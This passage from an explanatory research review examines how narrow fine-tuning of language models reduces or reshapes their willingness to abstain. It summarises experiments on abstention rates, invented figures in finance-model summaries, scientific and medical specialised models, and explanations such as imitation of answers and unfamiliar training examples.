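A company is more likely to want a model that performs a task well than one that recalls new facts word for word. Shi and colleagues' experiments are closer to that use. Besides the HotpotQA model described earlier, they fine-tuned another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The main experiments appear to have used LoRA, since the paper describes full fine-tuning as an additional check.

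Both models still abstained on many unanswerable questions. As with the FalseQA figures earlier, the F1 scores and refusal-rate differences show how many, if half the questions in each test are unanswerable. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses and $a$ the share of answerable ones. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u+a}$$

and the refusal-rate difference is $u-a$. On NEC, a test about non-existent concepts, the HotpotQA model had an F1 of 0.355 and a difference of 0.138, which gives $u \approx 0.24$ and $a \approx 0.10$. The same calculation for the other tests gives these refusal rates:

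| Test | What makes a question unanswerable | After HotpotQA: unanswerable / answerable | After MedMCQA: unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 54% / 4% | 54% / 6% |
| FalseQA | It has a false premise | 50% / 26% | 50% / 22% |
| NEC | It asks about an invented concept | 24% / 10% | 33% / 12% |
| RefuNQ | An invented term replaces a real noun | 20% / 3% | 39% / 9% |

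On a fifth test, SelfAware, which includes many philosophical and unsolved questions, the difference was 51 points after fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 46 after fine-tuning on MedMCQA. The HotpotQA model still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well on SelfAware and KUQ, with differences of 50 to 51 points, but poorly on NEC, with a difference of 14. The wording of a question about an unsolved problem often shows that nobody knows the answer. On NEC, the model has to recognize that a plausible-sounding thing doesn't exist, which is probably harder.

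These figures show how much abstention remained, but we can't tell from them how much was lost, because the main comparison is with repaired versions of the models rather than the original assistant. Shi and colleagues plot a substantial fall in abstention on FalseQA during HotpotQA training, but the low refusal rates on NEC and RefuNQ may partly reflect a weakness the original Llama model already had.

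It is also unclear how well the medical model learned its task. Its reported accuracy on MedMCQA is 10.3%, but random guessing among four options would give 25%. The score may be low because the scoring required the model to write out the answer or follow a particular format. If the model did perform worse than chance, its abstention rates are a poor guide to how successful medical training would affect abstention.

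Task training can also produce an abstention rate of zero. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions that each needed several facts from a supplied text. One copy of the model trained for 400 LoRA updates on 4,800 examples that all had enough evidence and an answer. This copy never abstained when the researchers removed necessary evidence. Another copy, trained with the researchers' own method on examples with and without enough evidence, abstained in 93.4% of such cases.

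The answer-only copy also scored best on ordinary questions. Its abstention score of zero calls for some caution, though, because Sato and colleagues measured abstention with a special marker that this copy had never seen in training. They may not have counted a reply such as "the text doesn't say", and they report no score for the model before fine-tuning.

### When abstention increases

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports exact counts from before and after fine-tuning. It uses TimeQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a document. The questions are about facts that change over time, such as who an actor was married to in a given year. In the easier of two training sets, 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, and the desired response to these is "No Answer".

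The researchers fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 assistants on this set for two passes, then tested them on SQuAD v2, a reading test that does not focus on dates, with 1,531 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,266 (83%) → 1,052 (69%) | 1,047 → 665 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 193 (13%) → 1,062 (69%) | 19 → 330 |

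The smaller model abstained less after training. Its correct abstentions fell by 17%, while its abstentions on answerable questions fell by 36%, so a larger share of its remaining abstentions were correct. The larger model abstained far more often after training, including on 311 more answerable questions.

The two models' abstention rates started 70 points apart and finished within a point of each other. This suggests that fine-tuning moves a model toward an abstention rate set largely by the training data, so the same data can lower one model's rate and raise another's. Training on the harder TimeQA set left a somewhat wider gap, with rates of 58% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger.

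Some of the 7B model's gain may have come from learning the expected phrase rather than from abstaining more often. Zhou and colleagues counted only the reply "No Answer" as an abstention, so the original model got no credit if it said in other words that the passage lacked the answer.

Reinforcement learning on the same dataset reduced abstention much more. After training on worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, under 1%. The reward scheme gave 1 point for a correct abstention, while a fully correct answer could earn 2.

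### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The four experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can rule out some explanations but cannot isolate the effect of any single factor.

| Experiment | What the model had to learn | Training examples that abstain | Abstention on unanswerable questions afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, full fine-tuning | New facts | None | 0% |
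| Shen and colleagues, LoRA | New facts | None | 0–15% |
| Sato and colleagues, LoRA | Answering from supplied text | None | 0% |
| Shi and colleagues, LoRA | Answering factual or medical questions | None | 20–54% on four tests |
| Zhou and colleagues, full fine-tuning | Answering from supplied text | 12% | 69% |

Sato and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of training with and without abstentions, since they trained two copies of the same model on the same underlying questions. The copy that saw abstentions learned to abstain, and the other scored zero. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this pattern. But Shi and colleagues' models kept a good deal of abstention after training only on answers, so such training doesn't always remove it.

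**Unfamiliar facts.** In one experiment, *Stick to What You Know* varied how much of the training data the model already knew. The researchers started from the Qwen3-4B base model and used 2,079 training examples, 302 of them refusals. They broke the other responses into separate claims and checked which ones the base model could consistently recall. They then trained three versions, in which known claims made up all, half or none of the factual claims that depended on the model's own knowledge.

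Each version was then asked to write biographies of 500 people. The version trained on known claims refused 214 times, the half-and-half version 13 times, and the version trained on unknown claims 4 times. All three had seen the same number of refusals in training, so those examples did little to preserve abstention when half the other claims were unknown. On a second test covering a wider range of subjects, refusals fell less steeply, from 97 to 45 to 22.

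This is strong evidence that unfamiliar facts matter, but it comes from a base model learning to abstain rather than an assistant losing the ability. The training responses also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last.

Unfamiliar facts tend to affect a model late in training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the format of a question-answering task in the first one or two passes over the data and reached 93% accuracy on held-out facts. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn unfamiliar facts, but stayed stable when the researchers left those facts out.

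That experiment measured forgotten answers, and abstention may not decline at the same point in training. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, the answers were in the supplied text, so the model had no new facts to memorize, yet its abstention score was zero. If learning to give short answers is enough to displace "I don't know", the damage could occur in the first pass through the training data. Measuring abstention at regular intervals during training would show whether it does. Shen and colleagues do not report how many passes they used.

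The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors that Shen and colleagues also used. They measured the gain in accuracy on questions about those authors and the average change in score on four general tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

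| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain on TOFU / general change | Llama-3-8B: gain on TOFU / general change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | +30.0 / −9.6 | +30.5 / −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | +12.3 / −1.5 | +16.7 / −1.4 |
| LoRA | +28.8 / −7.4 | +29.2 / −5.3 |

With a small learning rate, the models learned about half as much as under standard fine-tuning and forgot about a sixth as much. For each point gained on TOFU, they lost roughly 0.1 points on the general tests instead of 0.3.

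Prashant and colleagues also prove a limit on how much one training step can increase a model's loss on its old tasks. With learning rate $\eta$ and current training loss $L$, the limit is

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. When the learning rate is small, the first term dominates. Halving the learning rate halves that term, and so does a fall in the training loss from 4 to 1. Unfamiliar facts produce a high loss at first, so early updates on such data can do the most harm. This is a worst case, however, and actual forgetting may be far below it.

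None of the four general tests measures abstention. The nearest measurement is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score on it by 13.9 points. These results don't show that a small learning rate also protects abstention, though it may well do so. The learning rate alone also can't explain the contrast between the experiments above, because Shen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used a rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, and their models ended at 0% and 69%.

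**LoRA or full fine-tuning.** LoRA leaves the original weights in place, but it offered at most slight protection compared with full fine-tuning in Shen and colleagues' experiment. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, it reduced general forgetting by about a quarter in one model and two fifths in the other.

Even that advantage may depend on how much the model learns. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B after each had taught the model about the same number of new answers. With full fine-tuning, the model had learned 191 answers on MedQA, a medical test, and forgotten 264 that it previously got right. With LoRA, it had learned 193 and forgotten 286. The two methods also caused similar amounts of forgetting on three other tests. The paper again measured forgotten answers, not lost abstentions.

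**Type of test question.** The same model can abstain often on one test and rarely on another. Besides the three versions described above, *Stick to What You Know* trained Qwen3-4B's base model on ordinary instruction data. This model refused 57% of the unanswerable questions on FalseQA, 44% on NEC and 51% on RefuNQ. When asked for biographies of 500 real people, it refused only 4 times, although evidence supported just 36% of the claims it made. Qwen's own assistant of the same size refused 243 times.

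Most of the people in the biography test were presumably obscure to the model, and their ordinary names lacked the kind of clue that a false premise or a strange word gives. Shen and colleagues found something similar when they replaced their 187 questions with ones about fictional contracts and authors outside the training set. The new questions lacked cues such as the word "imaginary", and the existing methods they had compared with their own did worse on them.

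## Do models specialized for finance, science and medicine guess more?

Fictional contracts and trivia questions are useful in laboratory experiments, but a bank or hospital would use a model adapted to its own field. Most comparisons find that these specialized models make at least as many factual errors as general ones. This is limited evidence that they guess more, because few of the tests let a model decline to answer. The best evidence that specialization makes models less willing to abstain comes from finance. In medicine, only one closely matched pair of models was tested with the option to answer "not sure", and the result suggests the opposite.

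### Invented figures in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether a model leaves figures out of a summary when the source contains none. The choice is similar to abstention because the model must either leave something out or make it up. It isn't abstention in the usual sense, though, since the model still writes a summary and never has to say that it lacks something.

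Two finance models were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision to save memory. The "writing-only" model was trained on about 1,000 synthetic examples based on public financial texts, such as earnings summaries. The "full-mix" model started from the writing-only model and was trained further on about 500 finance questions and answers and 2,000 calculation exercises.

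Each version then summarized 240 financial texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to their regulator. Half the texts contained no absolute figures, though some gave percentages. A program flagged summaries with currency amounts that it could not trace to the source.

| Source text | Texts | Original model | Writing-only | Full-mix |
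|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no absolute figures | 40 | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with figures | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with figures | 40 | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| All | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The original model's 5.4% overstates its errors. Nearly all its flagged summaries came from real filings with figures, and Li and Liu found on inspection that the model had copied true amounts in a format that the program wrongly flagged. Such false flags may also inflate the fine-tuned models' rates on those texts. The texts without absolute figures are a cleaner test, because any currency amount in the summary must be invented. On these 120 texts, the program flagged one summary from the original model (0.8%), 116 from the writing-only model (96.7%) and 108 from the full-mix model (90.0%).

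For example, an excerpt from an Nvidia filing reports that data-center revenue rose 142% in a year but gives no dollar amounts. The original model's answer repeated the 142% figure. The writing-only model's answer included revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, none of which appears in the excerpt.

Many of the inventions were stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the writing-only model's summaries and 80% of the full-mix model's, but in none of the original's. The writing-only model put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the full-mix model put "USD 1011 million" in half of its own, whatever the source text was about. Li and Liu call this template injection. They suggest that the models learned what a financial summary usually contains, so they add revenue and cash flow figures even when the source doesn't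 mention them.

Both kinds of training taught useful skills. On an automatically scored five-point scale, the writing-only model improved from 3.8 to 4.9 at extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at listing risks, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 at summarizing. Each score is an average over only ten examples. Another version, trained only on calculation, came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 financial calculations, while the original model did so on none. A bank that tested only extraction or arithmetic would have seen a clear improvement.

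Li and Liu conclude that training in calculation makes models invent more figures, but their results only partly support this. The overall rise from 82.5% to 90.8% comes entirely from synthetic texts with figures. On real filings, the full-mix model did somewhat better than the writing-only model, whether or not the source contained figures.

The full-mix model was also trained on 3.5 times as many examples. To test whether quantity explained the difference, Li and Liu trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial writing, and the program flagged 64.6% of its summaries. They attribute the 26-point gap between the two models to the content of the training data. But on all 27 synthetic texts they checked, the control model repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, so it had little opportunity to invent anything. The 64.6% figure is therefore probably too low, which would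 make the 26-point gap too large.

The jump from 0.8% to 96.7% after training on financial writing is too large for these problems to explain, but it is less clear how far the result generalizes. The experiment used one old model with 7 billion parameters and a small set of synthetic examples, and Li and Liu acknowledge that other training data would produce other stock phrases. Data that included summaries without figures might not produce the effect. The paper also reports its main result inconsistently, giving the full-mix model's rate as 98% in the abstract and 90.8% in the body.

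Specialized models may add unneeded material in other fields too. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a software library's documentation. The model's replies averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, and 18% of the replies were wrong. The experiment measured only errors, and without scores for the original model, it can't show that fine-tuning caused them.

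### Scientific models and the models they came from

A larger comparison in science covers seven specialized models and the general model each was built from. The researchers asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts from five broad fields, and then to give references supporting it. They split the paragraphs into claims and scored how well a survey article on the concept supported them. For three pairs of specialized and general models, they also searched the web for support. A separate program checked whether the references existed.

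This design measures errors. The prompt asks for a paragraph, and every model wrote one for at least 2,494 of the 2,500 concepts.

| General model → specialized model | Support from survey article (median, 0 to 1) | Share of references that exist (median) | Concepts with no references given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.683 → 0.650 | 0.364 → 0.250 | 5 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.684 → 0.600 | 0.167 → 0 | 1 → 230 |
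| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.690 → 0.615 | 0.200 → 0.200 | 1 → 40 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.706 → 0.630 | 0.200 → 0.118 | 3 → 110 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.680 → 0.625 | 0.333 → 0.167 | 3 → 304 |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.647 → 0.651 | 0 → 0 | 1,223 → 91 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.682 → 0.684 | 0.333 → 0 | 7 → 7 |

Scientific training brought no overall gain in factual reliability. Support from the survey articles fell in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. The web check showed an improvement in only one pair, where OpenScholar-8B scored 0.651 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.619, so which of the two looks more reliable depends on the check.

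The survey-article score is weak evidence in any case, because the automatic check behind it agreed with human judgements only slightly more than chance would predict. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The web check's kappa was 0.27. The reference check did much better, agreeing with a manual check on 90% of 115 references. The specialized model did worse on the reference check in all seven pairs, including those with equal medians, though replies with few or no references may account for some of the difference.

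The last column of the table is loosely related to abstention. In five pairs, the specialized model omitted references more often than the general one. S1-Base-32B, for instance, gave none for 12% of concepts, while Qwen3-32B nearly always gave some. These omissions would count as extra abstention if they were refusals to cite, but the figures also include replies in which the program found no references, so they don't show that scientific training made the models more cautious.

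The researchers also report that scientific models sound more certain than general ones but are less certain internally. They scored the wording of each paragraph from 1 to 6 and measured internal certainty by the average log-probability of its tokens. The median wording score was only slightly higher for scientific models, at 4.87 compared with 4.84. Their internal certainty was lower, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 86% compared with 88% for general models.

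These are differences between groups of models, and the two changes seldom occurred in the same model. Only SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B both sounded more certain and gave their tokens lower probabilities than their general counterparts. Internal certainty rose in the three pairs with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a small drop may reflect an unfamiliar style as much as doubt about the facts.

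### Errors in medical models

Some medical comparisons are weak evidence about specialization because the models differ in too many other ways. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucination rates of around 60% for PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, far above those of DeepSeek-R1 and other recent general models. But both medical models are built on early versions of Meta's Llama, so the gap also reflects general progress since then.

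*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares models of similar size that read images as well as text. The general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma, on each of five types of medical image. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma have different origins, as MedGemma comes from Google's Gemma family. Like Kim and colleagues' experiment, this one measures errors rather than abstention.

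Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared two more closely matched models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the models saw a term from a patient's record and had to pick its definition from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical got 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other test, the models had to decide whether a word in a record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model got 58.8% right and UltraMedical got 53.1%, where random guessing would get 50%.

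On the jargon test, UltraMedical labeled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon in 367 of the 368 questions that only it got wrong. The general model made the opposite error, missing real jargon, in 196 of the 197 questions that only it got wrong. UltraMedical seems to have become much more likely to label words as jargon.

UltraMedical was also more confident when wrong. On the questions that only one model got wrong, the average gap between the scores for the two options corresponds to a confidence of about 95% for UltraMedical and 84% for the general model. UltraMedical was overconfident on the definition test as well. Neither test let the models decline to answer, so these results measure only accuracy and calibration.

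Keng and Sun then measured how much each part of the two models contributed to their answers. Largely the same parts mattered in both, but UltraMedical relied more heavily on a few that made the answer "jargon" more likely. Changing the weight given to each part, with no further training, raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon test from 53.1% to 56.1%. This suggests that medical training had strengthened an existing tendency. Keng and Sun can't be sure that the medical data were responsible, because they didn't control how UltraMedical was made. They tried to train a controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use.

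Medical training does improve test scores in other cases. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied three medical models: two versions of Aloe, built on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and MediPhi, built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5. All three generally did better on medical tests than the models they came from. But the Aloe models started from base models, so learning to follow instructions may account for part of their gain.

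MediPhi, by contrast, started from a model already trained as an assistant, as narrow fine-tuning usually does, and the fine-tuning seems to have helped it only a little. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the weight changes they had identified as the effect of fine-tuning, MediPhi's average accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%. The same operation cut the accuracy of the Llama-based Aloe model from 72.4% to 25.3%. These scores come from classification and multiple-choice questions, where guessing isn't penalized, so they don't measure abstention.

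Specializing a model doesn't always produce the overconfidence that Keng and Sun found. In the content-moderation experiment described earlier, supervised fine-tuning made an overconfident model better calibrated.

### When the model may say "not sure"

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, measured abstention directly. They showed models an answer to a medical research question and asked whether it was hallucinated. At first the models had to say yes or no, and later they could also reply "not sure".

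Pandit and colleagues report that fine-tuned medical models rarely use this option. BioMistral-7B chose it 0.8% of the time and OpenBioLLM-8B 0.3%. General models ranged from 1.6% for GPT-4o mini to 72.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, so the low medical rates are hard to interpret without results for the general models that BioMistral and OpenBioLLM came from, which Pandit and colleagues don't report. They did test both models that Keng and Sun compared.

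| Model | "Not sure" replies | Precision when forced to answer | Precision with "not sure" available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.8% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| UltraMedical | 30.3% | 56.4% | 49.1% |

The medical model, UltraMedical, declined about 17 times as often as the general one, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow fine-tuning destroyed a model's willingness to abstain. But declining more often doesn't seem to have helped. UltraMedical's precision, the share of answers it labelled as hallucinated that really were, fell when it could decline. If half the answers in the test were hallucinated, its precision of 49.1% is no better than guessing. By contrast, Qwen2.5-14B's F1 score rose from 61.9% to 76.2% when it could decline.

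When both models had to answer, UltraMedical had the higher F1 score in the main results, 0.619 against 0.522. That looks like a benefit of medical training, but it again comes from a readiness to say yes. If half the answers were hallucinated, the published F1 and precision imply that UltraMedical flagged about 59% of the false answers and 31% of the true ones. The general model flagged 39% and 10%. The difference between the two rates is 28 or 29 points for each model, so they were about equally good at telling true answers from false ones. (The main results give UltraMedical a precision of 65.7%, higher than the 56.4% in the comparison above, so the exact figures need some caution.)

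The general model almost never abstained on this test. Low abstention rates are common among general models on medical questions, and in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) the same Llama model abstained at most 7.4% of the time. A specialized model could hardly abstain less than that, so this kind of test would show a loss only if the general model abstained more often before specialization.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) measured abstention in several general models rather than legal ones by asking them about statutes without supplying the text. Exaone 3.5, with 7.8 billion parameters, abstained on 16.0% of questions and GPT-4o on 14.9%. Qwen's 8B model rarely abstained and got 36.9% wrong. These differences are large enough that the choice of starting model could matter as much as later legal training, but testing that would require comparing a legal model with the model it was trained from.

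Most existing legal tests would not reveal a change in abstention even with such a pair. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that almost all of them include the right answer among the options and count every error the same. But when a lawyer checks a citation, none of the candidate cases may support the argument.

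## Why does training on answers teach a model to guess?

Most narrow fine-tuning data pair every question with an answer, and researchers have proposed several explanations of how this affects a model. One is that the model learns to imitate the act of answering. Another is that it copies the kind of response its training examples gave to questions it couldn't answer. Both could explain why refusals disappear, but the second has more direct experimental support. A third explanation, interference, is that new facts corrupt old ones. This also has good evidence, but the evidence concerns wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Most of the experiments start from base models, which usually have little abstention to lose, so they show more about how training data shape a tendency to abstain than about how an assistant loses one.

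### Imitating the answer

SFT raises the probability of every token in the training response, including the first one, where the model in effect chooses between starting an answer and starting a refusal. In a simplified model with only those two options, the network gives refusing a score $r$ and answering a score $a$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so the chance of a refusal is

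$$p = \frac{e^r}{e^r + e^a}$$

If the training response is an answer, this choice adds $-\ln(1-p)$ to the loss. The derivative of this term is $p$ with respect to $r$ and $-p$ with respect to $a$. Each training step therefore lowers the refusal score $r$ and raises the answer score $a$, both in proportion to the refusal probability $p$, whether or not the model knows the answer.

Training on answers pushes hardest against refusing on the questions a model was most likely to refuse. Suppose a model refuses an unfamiliar question 80% of the time and a familiar one 5% of the time. The loss for choosing to answer is 1.61 on the unfamiliar question and 0.05 on the familiar one, and the gradient that lowers the refusal score is 16 times as large on the unfamiliar one. A single step that lowered the refusal score by 0.8 and raised the answer score by 0.8 would cut refusals on the unfamiliar question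 from 80% to 45%.

Training on familiar questions alone could have a similar effect. To reduce refusals on the familiar question from 5% to 0.5%, training must lower $r-a$ by 2.35. If $r-a$ falls by the same amount on every question, refusals on the unfamiliar question fall from 80% to 28%, even though the training data contained no unfamiliar questions. A real network can treat the two kinds of question differently, so the effect on unfamiliar questions may be smaller.

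This account could explain why Sato and colleagues' answer-only model, which had no unknown facts to learn, scored zero on abstention. It fits Shi and colleagues' models less well, because a large uniform shift would have removed more of their refusals.

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) considered a model that imitates a human expert whose confidence comes from information the model lacks. The model can imitate the expert most closely by guessing that information and then acting as confidently as the expert would. Gao pointed out that nothing in the model's behaviour shows that it has guessed.

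John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Schulman compared the information stored in a model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to answer from the graph. If the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to guess. Both answers are correct, so checking the data for errors would not prevent the problem.

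Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two things that might happen when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but which of the two happens is an empirical question, and readers raised reasonable doubts. One noted that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant, the SFT models hallucinated less than the base models. Another argued that training all of a network's weights could add the missing fact to the graph, much as pretraining does, so the model would no longer be guessing.

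### Copying the response to unfamiliar questions

Schulman attributes guessing to the training examples that a model can't answer from its own knowledge, whereas the softmax calculation applies to every example. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those unfamiliar examples have a special role.

They start from the point that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar examples before it has learned any of the individual answers. It only has to learn what sort of response such questions tend to receive. The best response that ignores the question, which they call an intelligent "blind guess", is

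$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training response to example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. In SFT, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mix of responses attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that the model falls back on this mix whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

They tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a base model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how little probability the base model gave the right answer. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread. In the other, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On that second set, splitting probability evenly between B and C gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per unfamiliar example,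 compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for splitting it evenly among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters and the second model's approached half B and half C. Both models still gave the right letter more probability on familiar questions.

A second experiment tested abstention itself, using the short trivia questions of TriviaQA. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the wrong ones to measure unfamiliarity. They then trained three models:

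| Training responses | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, placed at random | A mixture that did not depend on familiarity |

The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the model trained to refuse unfamiliar questions learned to refuse selectively. The number of refusals in a training set therefore poorly predicts whether a model will abstain at the right times.

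The pattern also appeared in reward models that judged whether an answer was correct. They tended to give unfamiliar answers high scores if the unfamiliar examples in training were all correct, and low scores if those examples were all false.

This account fits well with the made-up delivery address in Shen and colleagues' experiment, since every unfamiliar example in that model's training data had a definite answer in a fixed style. But Kang and colleagues took their test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, so their experiments don't show how far the fallback response spreads to other subjects.

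### Fitting facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model changes as it learns facts it didn't already know. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is.

The researchers first had to establish what the model already knew. They asked it each question using 10 different prompts, each containing four random example questions with answers. For every prompt, they collected the model's single most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

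| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right for every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right for some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the answers is right | 36% |

The training sets were all the same size but contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had substantially reduced its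 accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at its peak and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. When half the data are unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, also 4.2 points.

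These results partly answer Goldberg's second critic. After full training, the model answered every training question correctly, so it had stored the new facts, but it got worse at questions that weren't in the training data.

Training only on the facts the model knows best, the easiest remedy, was not ideal either. A model trained on highly known facts got 40.5% of test questions right, while one trained on maybe-known facts got 43.6%, mainly because it did better on other maybe-known facts.

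Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training examples with "I don't know". The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Training data (half known, half unknown) | Stage | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Peak | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answers throughout | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
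| "I don't know" for unknown facts | Peak | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

Training on the relabelled data cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered right answers by 6.7 points at the peak, so the model must have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. With longer training, the model trained only on answers gave more wrong answers, while the one trained on relabelled data abstained more and stayed equally accurate when it did answer. Kang and colleagues' account predicts this, because each model moved further toward the response in its unknown examples.

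PaLM 2-S, trained only on answers, never said "I don't know", even at its peak performance, before it had learned many of the new facts in its training data. This is limited evidence that it learned to guess simply by imitating its training examples, because it was a base model and may never have abstained much before fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on seven kinds of fact that did not appear in training. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these questions too, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3 for the kinds of fact used in training. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge in general. Learning where obscure places are can thus make a model worse at questions about who founded a company. Their experiments covered only one model, but later work found a similar fall in accuracy in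 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Which training examples change abstention

If the response to unfamiliar questions matters most, then a small number of training examples should have a large effect on abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for such examples in ordinary instruction data. They trained four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection, and used influence functions to estimate what each example contributed. An influence function predicts how some quantity $f$ would change if training gave one example $z$ slightly more weight:

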